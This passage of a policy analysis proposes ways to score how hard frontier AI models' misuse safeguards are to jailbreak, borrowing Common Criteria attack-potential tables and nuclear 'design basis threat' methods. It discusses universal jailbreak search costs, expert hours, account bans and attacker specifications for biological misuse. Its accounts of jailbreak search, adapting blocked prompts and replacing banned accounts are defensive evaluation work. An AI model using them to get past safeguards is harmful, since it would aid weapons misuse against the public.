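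The cost estimate assumes an attacker who similarly tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and, if it passes, on the other 95 in the full set of 103. For example, if each attempt costs 10 cents and one candidate in ten passes the quick test, a candidate takes 8 + (0.1 × 95) = 17.5 attempts on average. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 attempts and spends about $88. Without the quick test, the same search would take 5,150 attempts and cost $515. Timm and colleagues also raise the estimate when the successful jailbreaks are variations on one idea, because a model with ten unrelated weaknesses is easier to break than a model with ten versions of one weakness.

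This formula gives no finite cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because none of the jailbreaks was universal against them. Timm and colleagues therefore ask how common universal jailbreaks could be if the search found none. If three in every 1,000 random candidates were universal, a search of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would expect to test about 330 candidates to find one, and the estimated cost is about $14,200. They report this as a lower bound, with 95% confidence.

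The bound depends heavily on the size of the search. Testing ten times as many candidates without success would have raised it roughly tenfold, with no change to the model. The bound is also an average, so an attacker could get lucky. If three in every 1,000 candidates are universal jailbreaks, an attacker has about a 9% chance of finding one within a tenth of the expected number of tries.

Grok 4.5 has the same $14,200 bound in biology, where neither search found a universal jailbreak. The automatic grader may partly explain that result. Timm and colleagues compared it with 600 human judgements and found that it wrongly marked 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67%, too low to count as universal.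 The misses cannot be spread quite that evenly, because the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

In the other four domains, the cost ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues in effect define attack potential bands in dollars. They call a safeguard weak if breaking it costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that.

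The dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. Changing only the size of the quick test moves Grok 4.5's median cost across the domains between $122 and $925, though Grok 4.5 always remains the cheapest of the four models to break. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the cost of working time, replacing banned accounts, and the expert guidance that made universal jailbreaks much more common.

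### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, measures expert time instead. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, says it has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. In one comparison, it attacked the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second model's took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

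The effort needed to jailbreak a single model can also vary this much by type of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took the institute about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer that quoted only the five-hour figure would make the model's safeguards against, say, cybercrime look far stronger than they are.

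The institute's later results for cyber misuse are also given in hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six hours. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 says that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours.

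Yet Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results are compatible, partly because OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute reported its attacks, and partly because Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A buyer who saw only the $14,200 bound might not guess that a skilled team could need less than a day.

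Anthropic reports much larger numbers of hours, but they measure something different. Its constitutional classifiers are filters trained to block dangerous scientific help. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype over two months, or about 16 hours per person. They were looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In the general attack potential table, 16 hours of work scores at most 1 point for time, whereas 3,000 hours by one person would take well over a year and score 19.

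Anthropic also ran a public challenge, described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, in which 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the newest figure, over 1,700 hours of attacks on an improved system. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

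The institute's six hours and Anthropic's 1,700 therefore measure different things. One successful attack took six hours, so the least effort needed was at most that. The 1,700 hours were spent looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. This makes an easy one less likely, but the next person to try might still find one on the first day.

### The five factors for an AI model

None of these testers scores attacks with the Common Criteria table, so the translation below is only an analogy.

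| Factor | Equivalent for an AI model | Evidence today |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time to find a working jailbreak | Measured for some models, in units that are hard to compare |
| Expertise | Skill at jailbreaking, and knowledge of the subject | Partly measured |
| Knowledge of the target | What the attacker knows about the filters and how they work | Mostly assumed |
| Window of opportunity | Attempts and accounts before the developer cuts off access | Mostly assumed |
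| Equipment | Computing power, attack software and other AI models | Query costs measured, access to tools assumed |

**Expertise** covers both jailbreaking skill and subject knowledge, and one person may not have both. A jailbreaking expert might get a model to answer questions about a pathogen but be unable to tell whether the answers are right, while a microbiologist would notice a mistake but might never get past the model's refusal.

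Comparing random and expert-guided jailbreaks is a useful way to measure the first skill, although one person provided all the expert guidance. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but that is a judgement, not a timed result. Subject expertise is harder to measure. The institute notes that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

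**Knowledge of the target** could follow the existing levels fairly closely. Published research on a filter counts as public, and a report the developer shares with outside testers counts as restricted. The filter's exact instructions might be sensitive, or critical if only a few employees can see them.

Testers sometimes give the attacker this knowledge. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assumed that attackers could read the instructions given to the model and its filters, which outsiders normally can't. They reasoned that a defence that withstood these attackers would probably hold in ordinary use. But if the defence fails, the test shows only that an informed attacker can break it. As with an open sample of a smartcard, the tester would have to estimate how much the extra information helped.

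**Window of opportunity** depends on what happens after a suspicious request. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, scores 0 because nobody can cut off access. With a hosted model, the developer can ban the account or treat it with more suspicion. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If a tester's account is exempt from these measures, the hours of expert work in the test can understate the effort an ordinary attacker would need.

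**Equipment** would be standard for most published attacks, which need a computer and a paid account. The search against Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $278, well within the smartcard guide's limit for standard equipment. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, a search on that scale would easily count as bespoke under the guide. But OpenAI used those hours to look for weaknesses, and an attacker who needs only one might use fewer.

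### A jailbreak in points

Suppose an expert spends a month finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, using published information and an ordinary computer. Most of the work happens on other models, so the expert needs less than a day with the target and fewer than ten accounts. In the general table, this attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for access and 0 for equipment, for a total of 11. That is in the Enhanced-Basic band, so a product with this weakness could meet level 2 but not level 3.

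Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Total | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 and 2 |
| One week instead of a month | 8 | None |
| Two months | 14 | 1 to 3 |
| A proficient attacker instead of an expert | 8 | None |
| An expert in jailbreaking and an expert in chemistry | 13 | 1 and 2 |
| Restricted information about the filters | 14 | 1 to 3 |
| Sensitive information about the filters | 18 | 1 to 3 |
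| Three weeks with the target, or 40 accounts | 14 | 1 to 3 |
| Specialised equipment | 15 | 1 to 3 |

Most of these changes move the result by at least one level. Account bans that forced the expert to use 40 accounts would raise the safeguard to level 3, even if the model's refusals stayed the same.

The points and bands in this table come from judgements about other kinds of product, and nobody has calibrated them for AI models. A score of 11 therefore does not show that a model should receive a level 2 certificate, or that level 2 would be adequate protection against chemical weapons misuse.

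The lack of calibration is clearest at the bottom of the scale. The UK institute's seven-hour jailbreak would score 0 for time, 6 for an expert and perhaps 1 for access, for a total of 7. If the 10-minute attack on the earlier model needed only a proficient attacker, it would score 4. Both scores fall in the Basic band, so both safeguards would fail every level, although the later model took about 40 times as much expert time to break. The table gives the same time score to every attack that takes less than a day, and much of the measured progress has happened within that range. A table for AI would need finer steps at that end, perhaps for an hour, a working day and a working week.

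Wang and colleagues built a filter to stop a model from helping with bombs and tested it against 321 known jailbreaks. Only one succeeded, or 0.3%, but it worked consistently, so they counted the filter as broken. A Common Criteria evaluator would likewise judge a product by the easiest attack that succeeds against it.

### Finding it and repeating it

If accounts take the place of cards, the smartcard table's separate scores can show how much of the month's work the next attacker has to repeat. The last column covers the case where the developer has blocked the published prompt, so the next attacker needs several days and more than ten accounts to adapt it.

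| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Repeating it from a published prompt | Repeating it after the developer blocks that prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Just under a month: 3 | Under an hour: 0 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Accounts | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 30: 2 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Standard: 2 |
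| **Total** | **9** | **2** | **12** |

If anyone can paste in the published prompt, the two phases total 11 points, which is too low for any level on the smartcard scale. If the next attacker has to adapt the prompt, the total is 21, enough for level 3. The discovery was equally hard in both cases, and the 10-point difference comes entirely from the developer's response.

Unlike many smartcard issuers, the developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every user at once. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the widely circulated versions. They also expected the underlying ideas to still work, so the last column may be closer to what happens in practice. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the low score in the middle column could be permanent.

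### Parallel attempts and AI help

Time is a poor measure of effort when software can make many attempts at once. In their first stage, Timm and colleagues tried each of 1,500 jailbreaks on 40 requests, making 60,000 attempts per model. If each attempt took a minute, the search would take about 42 days over one connection and an hour over 1,000. The general table would give the one-connection search 7 points and the 1,000-connection search none, although both make the same attempts.

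One fix would be to count only people's working time as elapsed time and to rate automated work as equipment, by its cost. ENISA's rule of dividing unattended machine time by three adjusts for a machine that runs overnight, but not for a thousand machines running in parallel. Testers should also record the number of attempts so that others can recalculate the cost when prices change.

Automation can also reduce the expertise an attack requires. Random search needs little jailbreaking skill once someone has built the software. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. If such a tool let a proficient attacker do the expert's month of work in a week, the hypothetical jailbreak's score would fall from 11 points to 5.

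Testers could rate expertise on the assumption that the attacker has a fixed set of publicly available AI tools, listed by name and version. To measure how novices perform instead of guessing, they could give those tools to people who have never jailbroken a model and time their attempts. They would have to update the list and repeat the trial as tools improved.

### Chance and partial answers

Language models can give different replies to the same request, so a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent and every non-refusal is useful, an attacker would need an average of 2.4 attempts to get an answer from GPT-5.6 Sol and about 12 to get one from Astra.

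The difference barely affects the score for an attacker who needs a single answer. If OpenAI closed each account after five attempts (a hypothetical limit), that attacker would need one account for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and three for the newer one, Astra. Both count as easy access in the table. An attacker who needed 50 answers would go through about 25 accounts with GPT-5.6 Sol and 118 with Astra, so access would score 4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 for Astra.

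One way to include chance is to score a whole project instead of one answer. The test would specify how many answers the attacker needs, and testers would count the attempts and accounts required to get them. Counting attempts is better than multiplying a success rate because attempts may not be independent. If each failure makes the developer more suspicious of the account, later attempts will have a lower chance of success than average.

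Partial answers are hard to score because testers set different thresholds for success. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on 75% of requests, while Cunningham's test required detailed answers to all eight questions. A jailbreak that worked on exactly 75% of requests would have a 10% chance of passing the eight-question test with one attempt per question (0.75^8). HackerOne described one winning entry in Anthropic's public challenge as "borderline-universal", which shows how hard a threshold is to apply. Hours of effort are therefore hard to compare between tests that define success differently.

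Testers could instead report the effort needed to get help with several shares of the requests, such as half, three-quarters and all of them. They could compare the detail of each answer with what the same model gives without safeguards. An attacker might get half of the answers after an hour and the rest only after a month, and a single pass mark would capture only one of these times.

Testers also need to measure how often models give unsafe replies without a jailbreak. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. The rate of unsafe replies was 18.65% with a jailbreak and 11.08% without one, so a tester who reported only the first figure would overstate the jailbreaks' effect. They also found that automatic graders tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. FAR.AI's grader mostly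 made the opposite error, so testers need to check each grader against human judgements.

### Models that keep changing

A certificate for one exact version is poorly suited to a hosted model, because the model can change soon after it is tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, while the July versions remained in use in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. Two people could therefore be using different models with the same name. The filters around a model can also change separately from the model. After the UK institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, and according to The Decoder the institute could not verify the final version.

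A full evaluation after every update would be impractical, but a certificate valid for five years would mean very little. A workable compromise is to attach each score to a version and a date, and rerun every known jailbreak whenever the model or its filters change. OpenAI says it runs such tests on GPT-6 Astra. These tests take little work, but they find only known weaknesses, so somebody also has to keep looking for new ones. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for new universal jailbreaks and lists continuous assessment among its aims.

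### What a test report should record

If testers published the details behind each score, readers could recalculate it when the table, the tools or the model changed. The entries below describe an invented test.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | August version through the paid API, with all filters and account bans active, tested August 3–28 |
| Requests | 72 on chemical weapons, of which the model answered one without a jailbreak |
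| Success | 60 answered in about as much detail as the model gives without safeguards |
| Grading | Automatic, and missed 12% of the successes that human reviewers found |
| People | One jailbreaking expert for 110 hours, and one chemist for 6 hours to check the answers |
| Knowledge of the defences | Published papers only |
| Access | 2,400 attempts, with seven accounts closed |
| Tools | One public AI assistant, and $900 of queries |
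| Repeating the attack | A student with no jailbreaking experience followed the notes in 40 minutes, using one new account |
| Unsuccessful work | Another 300 hours on four other approaches |
| Not tested | Automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies |
| After the fix | The original prompt failed on September 4, but the expert found a new version in 9 hours |

The entries on unsuccessful and untested approaches matter most when testers find nothing, though they are easy to leave out. A result of "no universal jailbreak found" could follow an afternoon's work or 1,700 hours, and the testing could have covered every known type of attack or only the easiest to try.

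None of these entries reveals how the jailbreak works, so outsiders could check the arithmetic without seeing the attack. A smaller group could check the attack itself. Maple and colleagues, for example, withhold their attack prompts from the public but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and Timm and colleagues offer an unredacted report to governments, developers and established researchers.

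Two evaluators could disagree about this invented test. One might rate access as moderate because the expert worked on the live model for almost a month, which gives a total of 14 and allows level 3. The other might rate access as easy because a real attacker could do most of the work on a different model, which gives a total of 11 and allows only level 2. From the dates, attempts and accounts, readers can see that the evaluators disagree only about access. A further test on another model could settle the disagreement.

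## Setting a design basis threat for AI misuse

A test report can show that a jailbreak took an expert 110 hours and seven accounts. Whether that makes the safeguards strong enough depends on which attackers the developer is supposed to stop. Proposals for AI safeguards do not seem to use the term "design basis threat", but developers' safety frameworks do name attackers, and one group of researchers has defined an attacker in enough detail to test against.

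### The attackers that developers name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* each distinguish a weaker and a stronger attacker for chemical and biological weapons.

| Company | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a known type of weapon | A team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from top programs, who want to develop a new weapon |
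| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background who wants to create a known threat | An expert who wants to develop a highly dangerous new one |

These definitions identify the people a model might help. To test safeguards, a developer also needs to know how hard those people will try to get around them. The novice in OpenAI's definition could spend an evening or a year on jailbreaks, and could have one account or a hundred.

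Anthropic comes closer to a DBT in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once a model can help with known weapons, Anthropic wants developers to show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that jailbreaks are hard to use reliably for long. Once a model can replace the rare experts needed for new weapons, even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, the attackers include insiders, up to the company's chief executive, and users backed by the most capable states.

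Anthropic does not promise to meet all of these recommendations itself. For the stronger attacker in the table, it promises protections at least as strong as those for the weaker one, applied to more kinds of use. Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the policy's third version, that it developed those protections mainly for attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise, so the minimum it promises against a team with millions of dollars is protection designed mainly for much weaker attackers.

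The definitions also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, notes that Anthropic used to describe the stronger attacker as a "moderately resourced" team with expert backing. In May 2026, Anthropic switched to asking whether a model could replace world-leading specialists, and called this a clarification. Unless both versions give figures for the team's money, time and skill, outsiders can't tell whether the attacker became stronger.

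*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out five steps for developers. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers and any assumptions. It then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence, but the requirements can come from the company's own policies. A developer could therefore complete all five steps while assuming a weak attacker, such as one who gives up after ten minutes.

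*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. It sketches a set of "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequately protected against different attackers. It also calls for separate results for each way a company offers a model, because the safeguards can differ. A public chatbot with every filter switched on might withstand an attacker who could easily misuse the same model through a service for trusted customers.

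The nearest existing scale is for theft of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A 2024 RAND study set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs to top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a later RAND study, used these levels to guide interviews about where AI companies need government help. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for models that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon. The scale doesn't transfer directly to misuse. Jailbreaking a model requires only an account, not breaking into a company's computers, so someone who could never steal the weights might still be very good at it.

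### A novice with $30,000

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker more exactly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold. This one is for an imaginary AI assistant, and the attacker is a novice who has little or no relevant experience, works alone and has less than $30,000. A misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

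The developer hires testers who are on average more competent than the novice and have at least the same resources. The testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester has obtained after each hour of work. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards).

Next, the developer estimates what the delay does to the risk. Clymer and colleagues use this formula:

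R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying. Safeguards delay each answer, so the attacker needs more time to reach the same chance of success, but they don't change how long attackers are willing to work.

Suppose there is one attempt a year. With an unprotected model, an attacker who works for at least ten weeks has a 10% chance of success, and one who stops earlier has none. If 40% of attackers last ten weeks, the expected number of successes is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. If safeguards add 20 weeks of work and only 5% of attackers last the full 30 weeks, the expected number falls to 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without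 the model.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The share of attackers who would persist for 30 weeks is probably the hardest input to estimate, and if it were 20% instead of 5%, the risk would be four times as high. But the calculation at least includes the risk from these attackers. Under a DBT alone, with a 26-week attacker, the safeguards in this example would pass, and nobody would have to ask how many attackers might continue for another month.

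### Deriving an attacker for biological misuse

The IAEA's procedure for nuclear sites can also produce an attacker for a chatbot that gives advice on biology. It starts with evidence about real adversaries. Timm and colleagues point to lone actors who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and daily operations, and governments that used them for cyberattacks. None of these cases is a biological attack, so an authority would also need older ones:

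- In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon made about 750 people ill by contaminating salad bars with salmonella.
- In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed, and it killed people with the nerve agent sarin instead.
- In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that an Army biodefence scientist had sent them.

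The authority then screens the adversaries by the harm each could do with an unprotected model. As in the nuclear procedure, it ignores the company's existing safeguards at this step. OpenAI's framework treats a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe. None of the three cases reached 50 deaths, but that is not a good reason to remove all three groups, because they might do more harm with an unprotected model.

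Barriers outside the company are harder to deal with. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because an attacker may also need a laboratory and dangerous materials. The forum is an industry body, so its members benefit if others share the responsibility, but the point is sound. An authority could reasonably take these barriers into account when deciding what an adversary can do. It would then have to check that they still exist, since a chatbot's safeguards might no longer be adequate if laboratory work became much easier.

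Four types of attacker remain after this screening: a lone novice, a small group with some scientific training, a well-funded team with experts, and a government weapons program. The authority now has to set a policy limit. If the model can help only with known agents, the authority might set the limit at the small group, since experts would gain less from the model's advice. If the model could also help develop new agents, the limit would have to include the well-funded team. A government program can hire its own specialists and build its own models, so the authority could reasonably exclude it in both cases.

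The following specification for the small group is illustrative. The $30,000 figure comes from Clymer and colleagues' description of a lone novice, and the figure of 50 deaths comes from OpenAI. The other figures are invented.

| Attribute | Specified attacker |
|---|---|
| Aim | To make and release a known biological agent that could kill more than 50 people |
| Team | Three people, with no help from inside the AI company |
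| Scientific skill | One has an undergraduate biology degree, and none has worked with dangerous pathogens |
| Jailbreaking skill | Can follow and adapt published methods but not invent a new type of attack |
| Money | $30,000, of which up to $5,000 is for getting past the safeguards |
| Time | Six months, including up to 300 hours of work on the safeguards |
| Accounts | 20, some of them bought or opened in other people's names |
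| Knowledge and tools | Anything public or for sale, including jailbreaks and other AI models |
| Required result | The group gets useful answers to no more than 10% of a fixed set of harmful requests |
| Not covered | Well-funded expert teams, government programs, insiders and stolen weights |
| Review | Every six months, and before each major model release |

One plausible group could have all these attributes, as the IAEA's method requires. Adding Aum's money and an Army scientist's skill to them would break that rule.

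The specification makes existing results easier to interpret. In the invented test at the start of this section, a student repeated the expert's jailbreak in 40 minutes from written notes. If those notes were public, the specified group would succeed easily. If they were secret, the group would have to find the method itself within 300 hours, and the test did not measure whether people with less skill than the expert could do that.

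A specification should also include an acceptable chance of failure, because an attacker whose budget is below the average cost of a jailbreak may still find one. Timm and colleagues reported a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest models, which is almost three times the $5,000 that the specified group can spend on getting past the safeguards. If universal jailbreaks were as common as that bound allows, $5,000 would buy about 116 tries and a 30% chance of finding one.

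### Running the test

Account bans make such a test awkward, because a tester who keeps losing accounts learns less about the other safeguards. Clymer and colleagues would let testers keep their accounts, but tell them when they would have lost one and add time to their score. A separate team would measure how long it takes to replace an account, and experts would estimate the effect of illegal methods that testers can't try, such as using stolen identities.

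Suppose a tester gets past the filters after 40 hours and would have lost 15 accounts on the way. If replacing each account takes eight hours, the attack takes 160 hours in total. The specified group has 300 hours and 20 accounts, so the safeguards fail. If better identity checks raised the replacement time to 20 hours, the attack would take 340 hours and the safeguards would pass with the same filters.

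Testers also need to know how such a group would behave. Cybersecurity teams often use ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the research organisation MITRE created for exercises with simulated attacks. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) suggests that similar shared catalogues could help with AI misuse. A catalogue would make tests by different companies more alike, although it could list only methods that somebody has already seen or imagined.

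The choice of testers also matters. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, warns that trials of how much a model helps people may not simulate the most likely attackers or the facilities they could use. Professional jailbreakers are better at finding weaknesses than the specified group, and paid student volunteers may give up sooner than someone determined to kill. A developer could use the professionals to find jailbreaks and then test whether less skilled people can find or repeat them.

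### What the nuclear record implies

Developers should assess the threat before they ask what they can stop. GAO complained that industry's view of what was feasible appeared to have influenced the NRC's threat assessment in 2003. A change at Anthropic in May 2025 raised a similar suspicion, although it concerned theft of the model rather than misuse. On May 14, the company widened the group of insiders its security standard did not have to stop. Until then, according to Anthropic, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, the company announced that it had activated the standard.

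*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an online critique, guesses that Anthropic couldn't meet the older version. The company may instead have dropped an unrealistic demand. A threat assessment with a recorded date, finished before anyone considered feasibility, would have made it much easier to tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's current policy is better in this respect because it lists what the industry should withstand separately from what the company plans to do, so readers can see where the plans fall short. However, the industry list, which is the stricter one, no longer binds anyone.

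The authority should also publish its criteria for which threats a company need not defeat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy that required protection against "non-state adversaries". This wording has the same problem as the NRC's exclusion of enemies of the United States. A chatbot company sees an account, a payment and some messages, and often can't tell whether a government is behind them. Its safeguards should also stop a government employee who uses a $20 subscription and a public jailbreak.

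Criteria based on capability would be easier to apply. Under such criteria, a developer might not have to defeat an attacker who can recruit its staff or forge identity documents in bulk, or an attack that only someone with police powers could stop. Cost could also be a criterion, as long as the authority openly states its weight.

The authority could also ask how much risk remains from the attackers it leaves out. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits on risk, such as a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage with an AI system must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. In the earlier example, every remaining success comes from attackers who persist for 30 weeks, about a month longer than the specification covers. If the authority could not accept one success every 200 years, it would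 have to extend the specification or find someone else to reduce the remaining risk.

The sample specification excludes well-funded teams, but somebody still has to watch for them. The obvious candidates are police, intelligence agencies, and companies that sell DNA and laboratory equipment. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share ideas for early detection with policymakers. Sharing these ideas is useful, but it doesn't oblige any agency to act. A specification could name the agency responsible for each excluded attacker and require the developer to report signs of that attacker.

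Finally, testers should be free to exceed the specification. A developer that knows the test stops at 20 accounts might design its bans around that number, much as guards in one nuclear exercise left their positions once they had accounted for the expected number of attackers. After the official test, testers could continue with 50 accounts, an expert jailbreaker or another 300 hours. The result wouldn't have to affect whether the model passes, but it would show how close the safeguards are to failing. One of Anthropic's longer-term goals is for its own testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined, which would go well beyond the group in the sample specification.

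The NRC keeps the numbers in its design basis threat secret, but an AI authority would have less reason to. An attacker gains little from learning that a company must withstand three people with $30,000. The rules that trigger a ban are more sensitive, and the company could keep those secret.

### Where the analogy is weak

People attack nuclear plants very rarely, but they try to jailbreak chatbots all the time, from anywhere in the world. Even if the specified group would almost certainly fail to find a jailbreak itself, someone else may find one and publish the method, which the group can then copy. If 1,000 hobbyists each have a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds that month is about 63%.

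The best reply is to test the company's response as well as its filters. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer keeps testing after release, buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice, updates its safeguards every 24 hours, and commits to correcting any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In their example simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, because a novice still needs time to carry out an attack. This reply fails for attacks that take only a few days, a problem they leave open.

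Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. Weak security at one nuclear plant doesn't make another plant easier to attack, but someone refused by one chatbot can ask another the same question. Suppose three models give equally useful advice on biology, and jailbreaking them takes 200 hours, 150 hours and two hours. An attacker who knows this needs only two hours, even if the first model is improved so that jailbreaking it takes 1,000.

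Developers have used this as a reason to do less. In the earlier policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. But the same fact also supports a single specification for all models with similar capabilities, which is how the NRC treats comparable plants. Developers already make some of the necessary comparisons. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, Meta compares each new model with similar ones, including other companies' models, to anticipate its risks and choose safeguards. A common specification would still do little about dangerous open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

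There is less evidence about people who would misuse AI than about truck bombers. Nuclear regulators could study hundreds of terrorist attacks, whereas biological attacks are rare and nobody can be sure how a chatbot would have changed them. However, the NRC wrote its first DBT without a credible threat, so thin evidence doesn't rule out a specification, though it is a reason to revise it often. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering a security incident, and give the agency powers to investigate. These reports would reveal much less about attackers who succeed undetected than about those whom companies catch, so an authority should not treat them as a full picture.

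The protected model may itself make the attacker more skilled, a problem with no real equivalent in nuclear security. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents can already choose and operate several specialised biological tools at a basic level, which may reduce the expertise people need. A model might likewise help its user write jailbreaks. If a specification defines the attacker as someone with a biology degree, that person could soon be able to do much more than the degree suggests.

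One solution is to specify the attackers' skill before they use any AI, and let the testers use every model on the market, including the one they are testing. The comparison also needs a fixed baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help to its stronger attacker against a world with only the best models of 2023. If each company instead compared a new model with the previous one, five releases that each raised an attacker's chance of success by 20% would each look modest, but together they would multiply it by about 2.5.

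### Who should set it

Developers know their own models best, see attempted misuse first, and can update a specification within days. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that the best practices for AI safeguards can change every year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new ones.

The case against letting developers set the design basis threat is that they would be writing the standard they have to meet. Anthropic argues in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its safeguards meet a standard it wrote itself, and the public can read only a redacted version of the report. Competition adds to the problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, and it justified its 2026 policy by arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others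 did not. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, object more broadly that AI companies are taking over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made democratically, and that talk of an arms race leads companies to accept too much risk.

Mitch and colleagues' comparison of American security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care offers some evidence on self-assessment. When the US health department began auditing organisations that had mostly assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic health records. The Defense Department had let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some did not even use multifactor authentication, a second check besides a password.

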